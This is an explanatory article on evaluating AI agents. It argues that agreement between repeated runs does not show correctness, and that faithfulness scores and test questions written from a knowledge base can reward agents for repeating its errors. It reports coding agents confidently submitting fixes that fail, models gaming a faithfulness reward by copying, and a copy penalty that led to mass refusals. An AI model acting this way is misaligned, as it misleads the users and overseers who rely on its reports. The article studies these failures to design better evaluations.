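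Between 5.5% and 10% of the 200 questions were consistent failures, depending on the model. These made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. A more accurate agent's errors can therefore be harder to detect by repeating the question, because a larger share of them are consistent.

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), a second study by the same researcher, found many more repeated failures in coding. Agents tried to fix 50 real bugs in Python projects, five times each. "Submitting" means handing in a fix instead of giving up or running out of steps, and a fix works if it passes the project's tests.

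| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs whose fix worked | Bugs with five submitted fixes, none working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

GPT-5 submitted a fix every time, but on 19 bugs all five of its fixes failed. A manager who saw only that the agent had finished every time would have no reason to suspect those 19. Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5 but finished least often, partly because it submitted nothing on some of the bugs it couldn't fix.

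An agent that fails to fix a bug five times hasn't necessarily made the same mistake each time, however. Mehta compared the text of the failed fixes and found that GPT-5's five attempts at a bug had an average similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for fixes to different bugs. Mehta takes this as evidence that the agent arrived at the same wrong fix each time. But any two attempts at one bug are likely to edit the same part of the same program, so they should be more alike than fixes to unrelated programs. GPT-5's average similarity over all 50 bugs, including those it fixed, was 0.29. If both figures use the same measure, its repeated failures were no more alike than its attempts in general. A fairer comparison is with bugs that an agent failed to fix and sometimes submitted nothing for. Mehta reports that the repeated failures were more alike than the attempts at those bugs, but GPT-5 can't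 be compared this way because it submitted a fix every time.

One bug gives clearer evidence. A program silently converted data that users added to a table, and the right fix was to remove the four lines that did this. Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning, and all five of its fixes failed. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way and also failed all five times.

The results also depend on which aspect of an agent's behaviour is compared. Claude was the most consistent of the four in how many steps it took, and it fixed the most bugs. But its fixes were the least alike, with an average similarity of 0.13, compared with 0.29 to 0.42 for the others. A bug can be fixed in many ways, so differences between coding runs don't necessarily mean that any of them is wrong.

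### Do more accurate models agree with themselves more?

A model can be inconsistent overall and still be more accurate when its runs agree. Llama was the least consistent model on HotpotQA, yet answering only when three runs agreed helped it more than it helped any other model. Whether better models are more consistent is therefore a separate question from whether a model is more likely to be right when its runs agree.

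Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of releases, the 15 models they tested became much more accurate, but the consistency of their successes and failures improved little. The models usually chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task.

Accuracy can also rise without consistency because a model that always fails a task counts as perfectly consistent. A better model that sometimes succeeds is more accurate but less consistent. On their research tasks, which have three levels of difficulty, Rabanser and colleagues typically found that consistency either rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder. They had looked for a dip at medium difficulty, which would be expected if agents reliably succeeded at easy tasks and reliably failed at hard ones.

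In an extreme case, the most consistent model can be the least accurate. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports this for Gemma 2 on clinical questions, where its accuracy was 33.0% to 43.5%.

### When is agreement evidence?

Bayes' rule shows what agreement can add. Suppose several runs give the same answer. Then

*odds that it is right = odds before repeating × P(agree | right) / P(agree | wrong)*

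where the last two terms are the chances that the runs agree on a question the agent gets right and on one it gets wrong. Agreement is strong evidence when wrong answers rarely agree. If wrong answers agree as often as right ones, the fraction is 1 and repeating the question adds nothing.

Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly every time and, on the other 40%, picks at random from four wrong answers. On those 40%, five runs all give the same answer with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, so when all five runs agree, the answer is right 99.7% of the time. Now suppose that half of the questions it gets wrong have a wrong entry in the knowledge base, and that the agent always copies it. Unanimous answers are then right only 75% of the time. If all of those questions have wrong entries, the figure falls to 60%, the same as the agent's accuracy on a single run.

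*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* shows the same effect without a knowledge base. Models answered each multiple-choice question ten times. In the table, a question counts as consistent if at least nine of the ten answers matched.

| Model | Temperature | Consistent questions | Accuracy on consistent questions | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 11% | 94% | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 53% | 81% | 59% |
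| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 98% | 81% | 81% |

The small model at a high temperature was seldom consistent, but when it was, it was nearly always right. The larger model was consistent on almost every question, so its consistency was almost no help to users in deciding which answers to trust. Raising the temperature makes agreement harder to reach, as the small model's results show. But it wouldn't help much with an entry such as the shop's refund page, because an answer with nearly all of the probability will usually remain the most common one at a higher temperature.

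Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested what a false passage does to this variation. They sampled 15 answers to each question from three small models, with no passage, a correct passage and a passage that another model had rewritten to include a plausible mistake. Without a passage, the share of correct answers varied widely from question to question. With a false passage, the models got a large share of questions wrong on nearly every attempt. These included questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and on those their internal uncertainty stayed low. The study didn't check whether the wrong answers matched each other, though they would if the models adopted the passage's claim.

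A search can remove the variation between a model's answers even when no document is false. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, describes a question about which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search led to Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and the model answered "Ramesses II" all five times.

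Julka sampled five answers per question from GPT-4o-mini, an older model, on six sets of questions. With an ordinary passage search, 59% of the 280 wrong answers showed no disagreement. With a search that also followed links between people, places and other named things, the figure was 42% of 339. Any method that looks for disagreement among the five answers could therefore catch at most 41% of the errors with the ordinary search. Even after 20 samples, 68% of the errors with the ordinary search on one set of questions were still unanimous.

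### Does a stable wrong answer prove that an entry is wrong?

The Osireion error was stable even though the passages were accurate, and GPT-5's repeated coding failures did not depend on a faulty document either. Models also make stable errors with no documents at all. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked nine closed-book models science and trivia questions. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all of them had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

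Tan and colleagues tested whether disagreement between samples could detect errors in four models. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. The drop follows largely from the definition, since a method that looks for disagreement can't detect errors without any. But it does show that the method becomes less useful as the errors that vary disappear and the stable ones remain. Tan and colleagues don't know what causes the stable errors, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data as one possibility.

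These closed-book errors rarely carried over to a different model. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A wrong entry in a shared knowledge base could mislead both models, so the same stable error in two unrelated models is better evidence of a shared source than a stable error in one. It isn't proof, because two models can also learn the same misconception or misread a task in the same way, as Claude and GPT-5 did with the table bug.

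An agent connected to a knowledge base may not be using it. When Julka restricted the search to the linked facts, with no ordinary passage search as a fallback, the model made 48 unanimous errors on the clinical questions, giving the same wrong answer every time. In all 48 cases, the search had found nothing and the model had answered from memory.

If the shop's agent says "30 days" ten times in a row, the refund page may be wrong, the search may have returned the page about exchanges, or the search may have found nothing and left the model to guess a common refund limit. Asking an eleventh time won't distinguish between them. Changing the number in a test copy of the refund page to 37 and asking again would show whether the agent is using that page.

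## Why can an evaluation miss errors in the knowledge base?

A formal evaluation of the shop's agent can miss the mistake on the refund page, just as repeated questions do. This happens when the evaluation compares the agent's answers with the knowledge base instead of the truth. Two common methods do this. One scores answers for faithfulness, meaning whether the documents in the agent's prompt support them, even if those documents are wrong. The other takes its reference answers from the same documents that the agent reads.

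### How a faithfulness score works

RAGAS, a popular evaluation toolkit, includes a typical faithfulness metric, whose steps *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) sets out. A language model acting as judge splits the agent's answer into separate statements. It then decides, for each one, whether the retrieved passages support it. The score is

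*faithfulness = supported statements / all statements*

Suppose the policy page says customers have 30 days to ask for a refund, but the real limit is 14. The agent tells a customer, "You have 30 days to ask for a refund, and we pay the return postage." The judge splits this into two statements and checks them against the page, which gives the 30-day limit but doesn't mention postage, so the score is 1/2. If the agent leaves out the postage, the score rises to 1, even though the 30-day limit is wrong. An agent that correctly answered "14 days" would score 0.

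Another toolkit, DeepEval, accepts any statement that the passages don't contradict. Under this definition, a system in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scored about 0.90 with passages and 0.978 without any, because there was nothing to contradict. "30 days" gets a perfect score under either definition.

Some researchers infer too much from a high score. *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026), which concerns software vulnerabilities, calls an answer "reliable" if all its claims follow from the retrieved text. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions about company documents, scores correctness separately because a faithful answer can still be incorrect.

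### What faithfulness is good for

Measuring faithfulness does detect a failure that measuring accuracy can't. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) points out that a model may recite a correct fact from memory without using the documents. That answer gets the same accuracy score as one read from the source, but the model's memory won't change when the shop updates its policy.

Models add a lot from memory unless told not to. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of three-part questions. On the parts it didn't cover, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 90% of the time. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material cut these rates to 0% and 6%. Mohammadi treated the material as authoritative and didn't test whether it was true, a sensible choice for isolating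 what the models invented.

The other advantage of such metrics is that they take less work. To score accuracy, someone would first have to find out the right answers. Without that step, the shop could score every conversation each night, including questions that nobody anticipated. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, notes that metrics of this kind have become standard for evaluating answers without reference texts.

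Automating that work is difficult. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, had people label 93,322 sentences from answers to search-engine queries. One annotator judged whether the supporting documents backed a sentence, and another judged whether it was true, with the help of web searches and reference works. One of the resulting categories is "faithful but incorrect", which the paper attributes to inaccurate or outdated sources. Ma and colleagues then trained a model to judge faithfulness first and reason from there to correctness. Its best version had an F1 score of only 0.34 for finding incorrect sentences. (F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that really are wrong with the share of wrong sentences that the model flags, and a perfect score is 1.)

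If someone establishes the correct answer separately, checking faithfulness helps to find the cause of an error. When a wrong answer matches the retrieved passages, the passages are probably wrong or the search found the wrong ones. The model is the more likely cause if the answer doesn't match them.

Used alone, though, the metric can discourage helpful answers. Mohammadi ran RAGAS on 20 answers, and all of them scored below full marks, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. RAGAS counted even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. It would presumably do the same to "this page may be out of date", so an agent that gave the customer that warning would score lower than one that only stated 30 days.

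The metric also doesn't measure omissions. When Santillana asked six models to explain Formula 1 race strategy in Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of supported claims, at 89%, but covered only 46% of the relevant facts.

### Training on faithfulness encourages copying

Developers also use faithfulness scores as rewards in training, which makes the blind spot more serious. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, tested what models learn from a reward equal to the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. The easiest way to earn it is to copy, because a passage nearly always supports a sentence taken from it. If ρ is the share of sentences a model copies, and *s_c* and *s_a* are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support, then

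*reward = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)*

In human labels of one set of answers, *s_c* was 98.1% for copied sentences and *s_a* was 87.8% for sentences the model wrote itself. At those rates, copying 70% of sentences instead of 40% would raise the reward from 91.9% to 95.0%, even though the model's own sentences would be no more reliable.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on questions that need long answers. "Copied" is the share of words that fall in runs of five or more words matching the passages exactly.

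| Training | Faithfulness | Copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Reward, with a penalty for departing from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

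All three kinds of training raised faithfulness and made the answers worse. The penalty for copying stopped it, but the model then refused most questions.

Pham and colleagues propose rewarding a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, it adds something to the question, and the passages support it. Across 20 combinations of model and question set, this typically cut the share of self-written sentences without support by 38%, and the models wrote more supported sentences of their own. But support is still judged only against the passages, so a model that restated the 30-day limit in its own words would earn the reward. A model that learns to copy more will probably copy more mistakes, but Pham and colleagues didn't test false passages, so their results don't show how much such training increases inherited errors.

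Some training data rewards models for repeating false information in a passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) took passages from two standard question sets and replaced the names that answered the questions with false ones of the same type. The resulting 99,094 examples are meant to train and test models to prefer the passage to their own knowledge. This preference is useful when documents are newer than the model's training data, but here a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

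### Scoring source and correctness separately

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) describes a benchmark that asks small open models questions about a neighbourhood. Each model receives a brief about the area, which software computes from public map and population data. The benchmark labels every claim in the answers by source (the brief or the model's training) and by correctness, instead of combining everything into one score.

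Perez illustrates the labels with an invented answer about central Paris. The brief lists 79 restaurants, so "over 90 restaurants" is a misreading. Placing the area in the Marais is correct recall, because the brief doesn't name the neighbourhood and the model supplied it from memory. "Three metro stations" is a hallucination, because the brief doesn't mention transport and the model made up the number. An ordinary faithfulness score would count all three claims as unsupported.

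But the benchmark checks claims based on the brief against the brief, which takes precedence when it conflicts with outside knowledge. Its Chicago brief lists no supermarkets. If the map had left one out, the benchmark would label a model's correct memory of it a "hallucination". The benchmark can distinguish misreading from invention, but it can't detect an inherited error. Detecting one requires a correctness label that comes from outside the source, as it did for Ma and colleagues' annotators.

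Other evaluations examine the source itself. *AuditKIT* (2026) is a toolkit for settings such as banking, and its checks include whether the documents were current on the date of the decision. That check would catch an expired refund policy if someone had recorded when it expired, but not a typing error in the current one. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) separately scores whether a source suits the question and whether the answer represents it accurately. The shop's policy page would presumably score well on suitability because it is the official source.

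### Test questions written from the knowledge base

To measure accuracy, the shop needs questions with reference answers. Public tests don't cover its policies and experts are expensive, so developers often have a language model write the questions and answers from the company's documents.

*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (Brehme and Jatowt, 2026) describes a system that writes test questions from a knowledge base. It picks a document, searches the knowledge base for similar ones and looks for a topic that connects them. A model then writes a question and answer that require several of the documents. A second model checks that the answer is correct, that the documents support it and that no single document is enough. If the question fails, the first model gets feedback and can try once more. Finally, the system adds other documents from the knowledge base, labelled as relevant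 or irrelevant, so that developers can test the search as well.

If the shop's refund page goes through such a process, the reference answer will be 30 days. The checking model is given the same page, so it has no basis for rejecting that answer. The evaluation then marks an agent correct if it repeats the mistake and incorrect if it answers 14 days.

This can reverse a comparison between models. Let *e* be the share of questions with wrong entries. On those questions, let *α* be the adoption rate and *s* the true accuracy. A test written from the knowledge base overstates accuracy by

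*e × (α − s)*

which is negative for a model that usually corrects the entries. Yang and colleagues' tests with clean and false articles provide realistic values for two models. The table assumes that 10% of questions have wrong entries and that every mistake on those questions repeats the entry's answer.

| Model | True accuracy | Score on a test written from the knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 93.0% | 97.0% |
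| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 92.3% |

A company relying on the second column would choose the model that copies more errors.

Brehme and Jatowt discuss bias from using the same source for the questions and the evaluation, but only bias in the search. Their system finds documents by similarity, so agents that search in the same way might find those documents more easily. The agents did retrieve far more of the relevant documents for the generated questions than for human-written ones (91% against 19% in one comparison). However, changing the search model had similar effects on both sets of questions, and Brehme and Jatowt conclude that bias from the generation process isn't the main influence on their results. This is reasonable evidence about search, but not about false documents. They acknowledge that they used "relatively clean corpora" and recommend testing on noisier data.

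Their test of unanswerable questions also penalizes correct answers that a model gives from memory. The test supplies only irrelevant documents and counts any answer from memory as a failure.

Generated tests may have other problems too. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) found that systems did better on generated questions than on human-written ones, possibly because the generated ones were simpler and shared more wording with the documents. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) argues that a good generated test shows how well a system covers its documents but doesn't represent what real users ask. Even with harder or more typical questions, the reference answer would still be "30 days" if it came from the same page.

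A reference answer can also be wrong when a person writes it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that an early version of its test included a question about the muon's half-life. The author wrote 2.197 microseconds from memory as the reference answer, but that is the muon's mean lifetime, and its half-life is about 1.52 microseconds. The judge would have marked the correct figure wrong every time. An outside language model, which didn't depend on the author's memory, caught the mistake when it reviewed the reference answers. Checking a shop's private policies requires a different independent source, such as the manager who sets them.

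### How often does Wikipedia contradict its own facts?

Many standard tests take their reference answers from Wikipedia, which is also the knowledge base in many experiments. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) measured how often statements in Wikipedia contradict each other.

An agent called CLAIRE starts with a single fact and searches Wikipedia for anything that contradicts it. Ordinary fact-checking can stop at the first passage that supports a claim, but CLAIRE keeps searching, using what it finds to guide the next search. It can look up background on people or places with similar names and use a language model to explain technical terms. It then scores how likely a contradiction is from 0 to 1, and a person checks the evidence.

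One contradiction concerns the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title to 1492, perhaps because someone entered his birth year by mistake.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. It flagged 44 as contradicted, and people confirmed 23. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 points at 99% confidence. The true share is probably higher, since CLAIRE can miss some contradictions.

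The 3.3% figure is the share of sampled statements that conflict with another statement in Wikipedia. The share that are wrong could be lower, because the sampled statement may be the correct one in a conflicting pair. It could also be higher, since the figure leaves out mistakes that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

The researchers also used CLAIRE to help assemble WikiCollide, a set of 955 Wikipedia facts that people labelled as contradicted or not. They selected facts likely to be contradicted, and 331 were. More than half of these contradictions involved numbers, and 23% were off by just one, often in a date. Readers can easily overlook such small differences.

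Contradictions are also hard for software to identify. CLAIRE, a tool for finding them in Wikipedia, had an AUROC of 0.75 on the test half of WikiCollide, where guessing would score 0.5. It sometimes confused people who shared a name, or treated rounding as a contradiction. It is more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with it than with search engines and chatbots. These results are for older models, so current ones may do better.

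The contradictions also affect standard tests. In AmbigQA, a set of questions that should each have one clear answer, Wikipedia contradicted about 4.0% of the reference answers. In FEVEROUS, a test of fact-checking systems, it contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported. One of these is the claim about the Duke of Châtellerault, which a system will accept if it finds the article about him but reject if it finds the table.

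Errors of this size are tolerable for most uses, but they matter more when strong agents are close to full marks. If the reference answer is wrong in half of AmbigQA's conflicts, an agent that always answered correctly would score 98%, and one that reproduced Wikipedia's mistakes could score higher.

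## How should an evaluation separate less variation from better accuracy?

The shop can find out what its knowledge base does to its agent by asking the same questions with different versions of the knowledge base. A thorough test has five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent reads before it answers the refund question |
|---|---|
| No knowledge base | Nothing |
| Irrelevant text | A page of equal length about the history of the high street |
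| Knowledge base as deployed | The policy page, with the mistaken "30 days" |
| Corrected knowledge base | The same page with "14 days" |
| Planted errors | The same page with "37 days" |

Many evaluations only compare an agent with and without its knowledge base. That comparison mixes the benefit of correct entries, the harm of wrong ones and any effect of a longer prompt. Comparing the deployed knowledge base with the corrected one isolates the harm from the shop's real mistakes. But the shop can correct only known mistakes, which may be few and untypical. If it plants errors instead, it decides how many entries to change and knows the exact wording of each changed entry.

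Yang and colleagues came close to this design in their tests with clean and damaged articles. They labeled every version of every article, kept them all in one index, and used a filter to select the versions for each condition. This is better than building a separate index for each condition, since the indexes might differ in other ways. But they collected only one answer per question in each condition, so we can't tell from their results how often repeated answers agree.

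### Choosing the irrelevant text

A longer prompt might change an agent's answers regardless of what it contains. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 14% to 85% as prompts grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information. Accuracy also fell when the researchers replaced the irrelevant words with blank space, or masked them so that the model couldn't attend to them.

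*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes that length is to blame. In its test with 32,000-token prompts, accuracy was 96–99% when the extra text was neutral and readable, but 48–54% when the same text was masked. Masking leaves long gaps of a kind that does not occur in training, and these gaps seem to lower accuracy. Blank space also lowered it. On a small Qwen model, about 4,000 tokens of blank space cut accuracy on exam questions from 59% to 36%, while readable filler cut it only to 57.5%.

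The shop should therefore use ordinary prose on an unrelated subject and match the length in tokens, as *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) does by padding an uninformative message to the exact length of the informative one. The test passages should also be as long as those the agent normally gets, because passage length can affect the result. When *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026) swapped closely related passages for unrelated ones, a Qwen model gained 4.5 points with 50-word passages and nothing with 80-word ones.

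### Planting errors that leave a trace

A planted error is a known, distinctive mistake in a test copy of the knowledge base. If it reappears in an answer, the evaluator knows the answer came from that copy.

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) invented a company, Baldrix Holdings, gave it a figure of 68.91 million, and planted a version with one digit changed. The false figure is plausible, but a model has practically no chance of guessing it. They never warned the models in the prompts that a record might be wrong, because they wanted to measure how models ordinarily read. They also saved every answer in full and marked the answers afterwards, so when a bug in their analysis reported a gap of 0.383 as zero, they were able to fix it without rerunning the experiment.

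The shop can't invent a new company, but a planted limit of 37 days serves the same purpose because hardly any shop uses that limit. To be safe, the shop can measure how often the agent says "37 days" when the page is correct, and subtract that from the rate with the planted error.

A test that plants an unusual figure such as 37 may understate the risk from a common one such as 30, though. Kawada and Kellis found that a model adopts a wrong answer much more readily if it already tends to give it. When Chen and colleagues gave models only false records about real facts, the models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least and 41% of the time for those they knew best. A test that plants errors only in public facts will therefore probably make the agent look more resistant than it is on the shop's private policies.

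The best method is to plant errors in a random half of the entries, then repeat the test with errors in the other half instead, so that every question appears once with a correct entry and once with a false one. If a leaflet and the policy page both state the refund limit, the shop must also decide whether to change one, which imitates a typing error, or both, which imitates an error that someone has copied. The agent that serves customers should never be connected to these altered copies of the knowledge base.

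### Reference answers from outside the knowledge base

The manager who sets the shop's policy should provide the reference answers, preferably before anyone has seen the agent's answers. Doing this for hundreds of questions takes a lot of the manager's time.

Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, avoids the work by creating the answers before the documents. The method, RIKER, first fills a database with invented facts. For a lease, these include the landlord, the tenant, the rent, the dates, and any optional clauses. Software then inserts the facts into templates to make documents, and writes questions whose answers it can look up or calculate from the database, such as the monthly rent in a particular lease or the total rent that one landlord collects. No language model writes the documents or marks the answers.

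Leases, sales reports and staff evaluations all draw on the same pool of people, so the documents are roughly as consistent with one another as a real company's files would be. The software can also generate a new collection at any time, so models can't have seen the documents in training. Roig tested 33 models this way and checked four of them on four separate collections. The two best models' scores varied by at most 1.5 points between collections, while the weakest model's varied by 6.1.

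RIKER's documents always match its database, so the published version doesn't measure inherited errors. An evaluator could easily adapt it by changing the rent in one lease but not in the database, then checking which figure the agent gives.

Roig cautions that a good score doesn't guarantee that a system will cope with a real company's files, although one that can't find known facts in these generated documents will presumably fail on real ones too. Testing on invented leases can't find errors in the shop's own pages either. The shop might therefore use generated documents to choose a model, and a smaller set of questions checked by the manager to test its actual knowledge base.

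### Repeating, rewording and searching

Each condition needs several runs. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents in 12 configurations and ran each configuration ten times on the same tasks, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove it. Someone who tested the deployed and corrected versions once each could therefore find a gap of several points even if the corrections had no effect.

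The evaluator should also word each question several ways and run every wording with both live search and fixed passages, as in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*. With fixed passages, the agent gets the same passages in the same order each time, and only the disputed number differs between the deployed, corrected and planted conditions. Live search shows what customers would experience, including cases where the search misses the policy page.

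With 200 questions, three wordings and three runs, each condition takes 1,800 answers. The two conditions without a knowledge base need no search. The deployed version, the corrected version and the two half-planted versions each need both kinds of search, which makes ten conditions and 18,000 answers in total. A small business could drop some combinations, but it should keep the corrected and planted versions because the most important comparison depends on them.

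### What to report

For each condition, an evaluation should report accuracy, agreement on right answers, agreement on wrong answers, and the adoption rate. It should report these separately for questions whose knowledge base entry is right, wrong or missing.

An evaluation should report accuracy and agreement separately because a change meant to reduce variation can raise or lower accuracy. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) removed the random choice of words from three agents that operate a computer. Two of the agents then succeeded on all three runs of more tasks. For the third, based on a Qwen model, the share of tasks with three successful runs fell from 22% to 17%, and the average success rate fell from 33% to 29%.

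The adoption rate depends on which questions go into the denominator. Suppose 30 questions have wrong entries, the live search finds 24 of those entries, and the agent repeats 18 of them. The adoption rate is 18/30, or 60%, which measures the risk to customers. Among the 24 wrong entries the agent saw, the rate is 75%, which measures the model more directly. A better search would raise the 60% figure even if the model stayed the same. *SSCBench* (2026), which plants faults in simulated shop and airline systems, reports adoption among the runs in which the agent met the fault. Yang and colleagues divided by the number of questions that a model answered correctly with clean articles. Each choice is reasonable, but figures with different denominators aren't comparable.

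Questions whose answers are missing from the knowledge base test whether the agent admits that it doesn't know. RIKER includes questions about people who appear in none of its documents and about clauses that a lease doesn't contain. In a larger test with such questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GLM-4.5 were almost equally good at finding facts that were in the documents (95% and 97%). But DeepSeek-V3.1 invented an answer to 17% of the questions that had none, compared with 2% for GLM-4.5. An average over all the questions would partly hide that difference.

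When an agent takes actions, the evaluation should also record them, as Mehtiyev and colleagues recommend. Success rates alone would not have shown the work their coding agents wasted.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose the shop tests its agent on 200 questions, and the manager finds that the knowledge base has wrong entries for 30 of them. Without the knowledge base, the agent answers 70% correctly among both those 30 and the other 170, which is generous for a shop's private policies but would be realistic for general product knowledge. With it, the agent answers 98% correctly where the entry is right and 20% where the entry is wrong.

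| | 170 questions with right entries | 30 questions with wrong entries | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge base | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Knowledge base as deployed | 98% | 20% | 86.3% |
| Change | +28 points | −50 points | +16.3 points |
| Corrected knowledge base | 98% | 98% | 98% |

The overall figure comes from 0.98 × 170 + 0.20 × 30 = 172.6 right answers out of 200. A report that gave only the rise from 70% to 86.3% would be accurate, and the shop would be right to keep the knowledge base. But the report would leave out a loss of 50 percentage points on the 30 questions, from 21 right answers to 6.

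The corrected version shows that fixing 30 entries would add 11.7 points overall, more than the shop could expect from most changes of model. If the corrected version had also scored 20% on those questions, the entries wouldn't be the cause, and the shop should look for a fault in the search or the model.

### Does agreement depend on truth?

The comparison between the corrected and planted versions answers this most directly. Suppose the agent gives these results with fixed passages, for questions whose entries are correct in one version and false in the other:

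| | Corrected entries | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 20% |
| Pairs of runs that agree | 96% | 96% |
| – on the right answer | 96% | 19% |
| – on the same wrong answer | 0% | 77% |
| Adoption rate | – | 79% |

The agent's answers agree with each other just as often when the entries are false, so for entries like these, agreement is no evidence that an answer is true. Among the agreement figures, only the two lines that divide agreement into right and wrong answers differ between the true and false versions.

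Agreement between runs could have been lower at the same accuracy. In the table, the agent nearly always resists the error on about a fifth of the questions and nearly always repeats it on the rest. Another agent might give the right answer 20% of the time and the planted one 80% of the time on *every* question. Two of its runs would agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. For that agent, a fall in agreement from 96% to 68% would be a useful warning, and repeating the question would catch some of the errors.

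Equal agreement has this meaning only if the agent adopts the errors. An agent that ignored the knowledge base and answered from memory would also agree with itself equally often in both versions, but its accuracy would be equal too and its adoption rate close to zero. The comparison should therefore cover facts the model can't already know.

The lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that agreement is equal, because a small test can miss a large difference. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a gap would still count as equal, perhaps 5 points in either direction, and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies inside that range.

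### Testing the same questions in pairs

All five conditions use the same questions, so an evaluator can compare them question by question. This is more sensitive than comparing two conditions' averages, because a question's difficulty affects both conditions similarly and largely cancels out.

The usual method for right-or-wrong answers is McNemar's test, which counts only the questions whose result changed between conditions. For example, if the agent answers the 30 questions with wrong entries once in each condition, it might get 16 right only without the knowledge base and one right only with it. If the knowledge base made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split as uneven as 16 to 1 would occur about 3 times in 10,000. The loss of accuracy is therefore almost certainly real.

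The test needs enough changed results. Even if every change goes the same way, five changes give a *p*-value of 0.06, and six are needed to get below the usual 0.05. *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared two models on the same questions with complete, incomplete, conflicting and no background information. Some of its groups couldn't be tested because they had fewer than five changed results, and in another group, a gap of 14 points wasn't significant.

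Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions a paired test needs. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% level, it amounts to

*questions needed = 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²*

where *c* is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction and *d* is the net change in accuracy. In the example, *c* is 17/30 and *d* is 0.5, so about 10 questions would be enough. To detect a loss of 10 points when 20% of results change, the shop would need about 150 questions with wrong entries. It has only 30, which is another reason to plant errors.

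In 40 comparisons between models on public tests, Kotawala found that pairing, where both models answer the same questions, typically reduced the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15. Several common calculators give the number needed for two separate groups, and the obvious way of adjusting it for pairing gives about half the correct number. In one example, distinguishing 65% accuracy from 60% takes 1,028 questions, but this adjustment gives 515.

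Related questions also provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If ten of the shop's 30 questions depend on the same refund page, their answers will tend to be wrong together. Kotawala checked nine pairs of neighbouring models at the top of one leaderboard and found that the test was too small to distinguish the two models in four of the pairs. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised that number to six.

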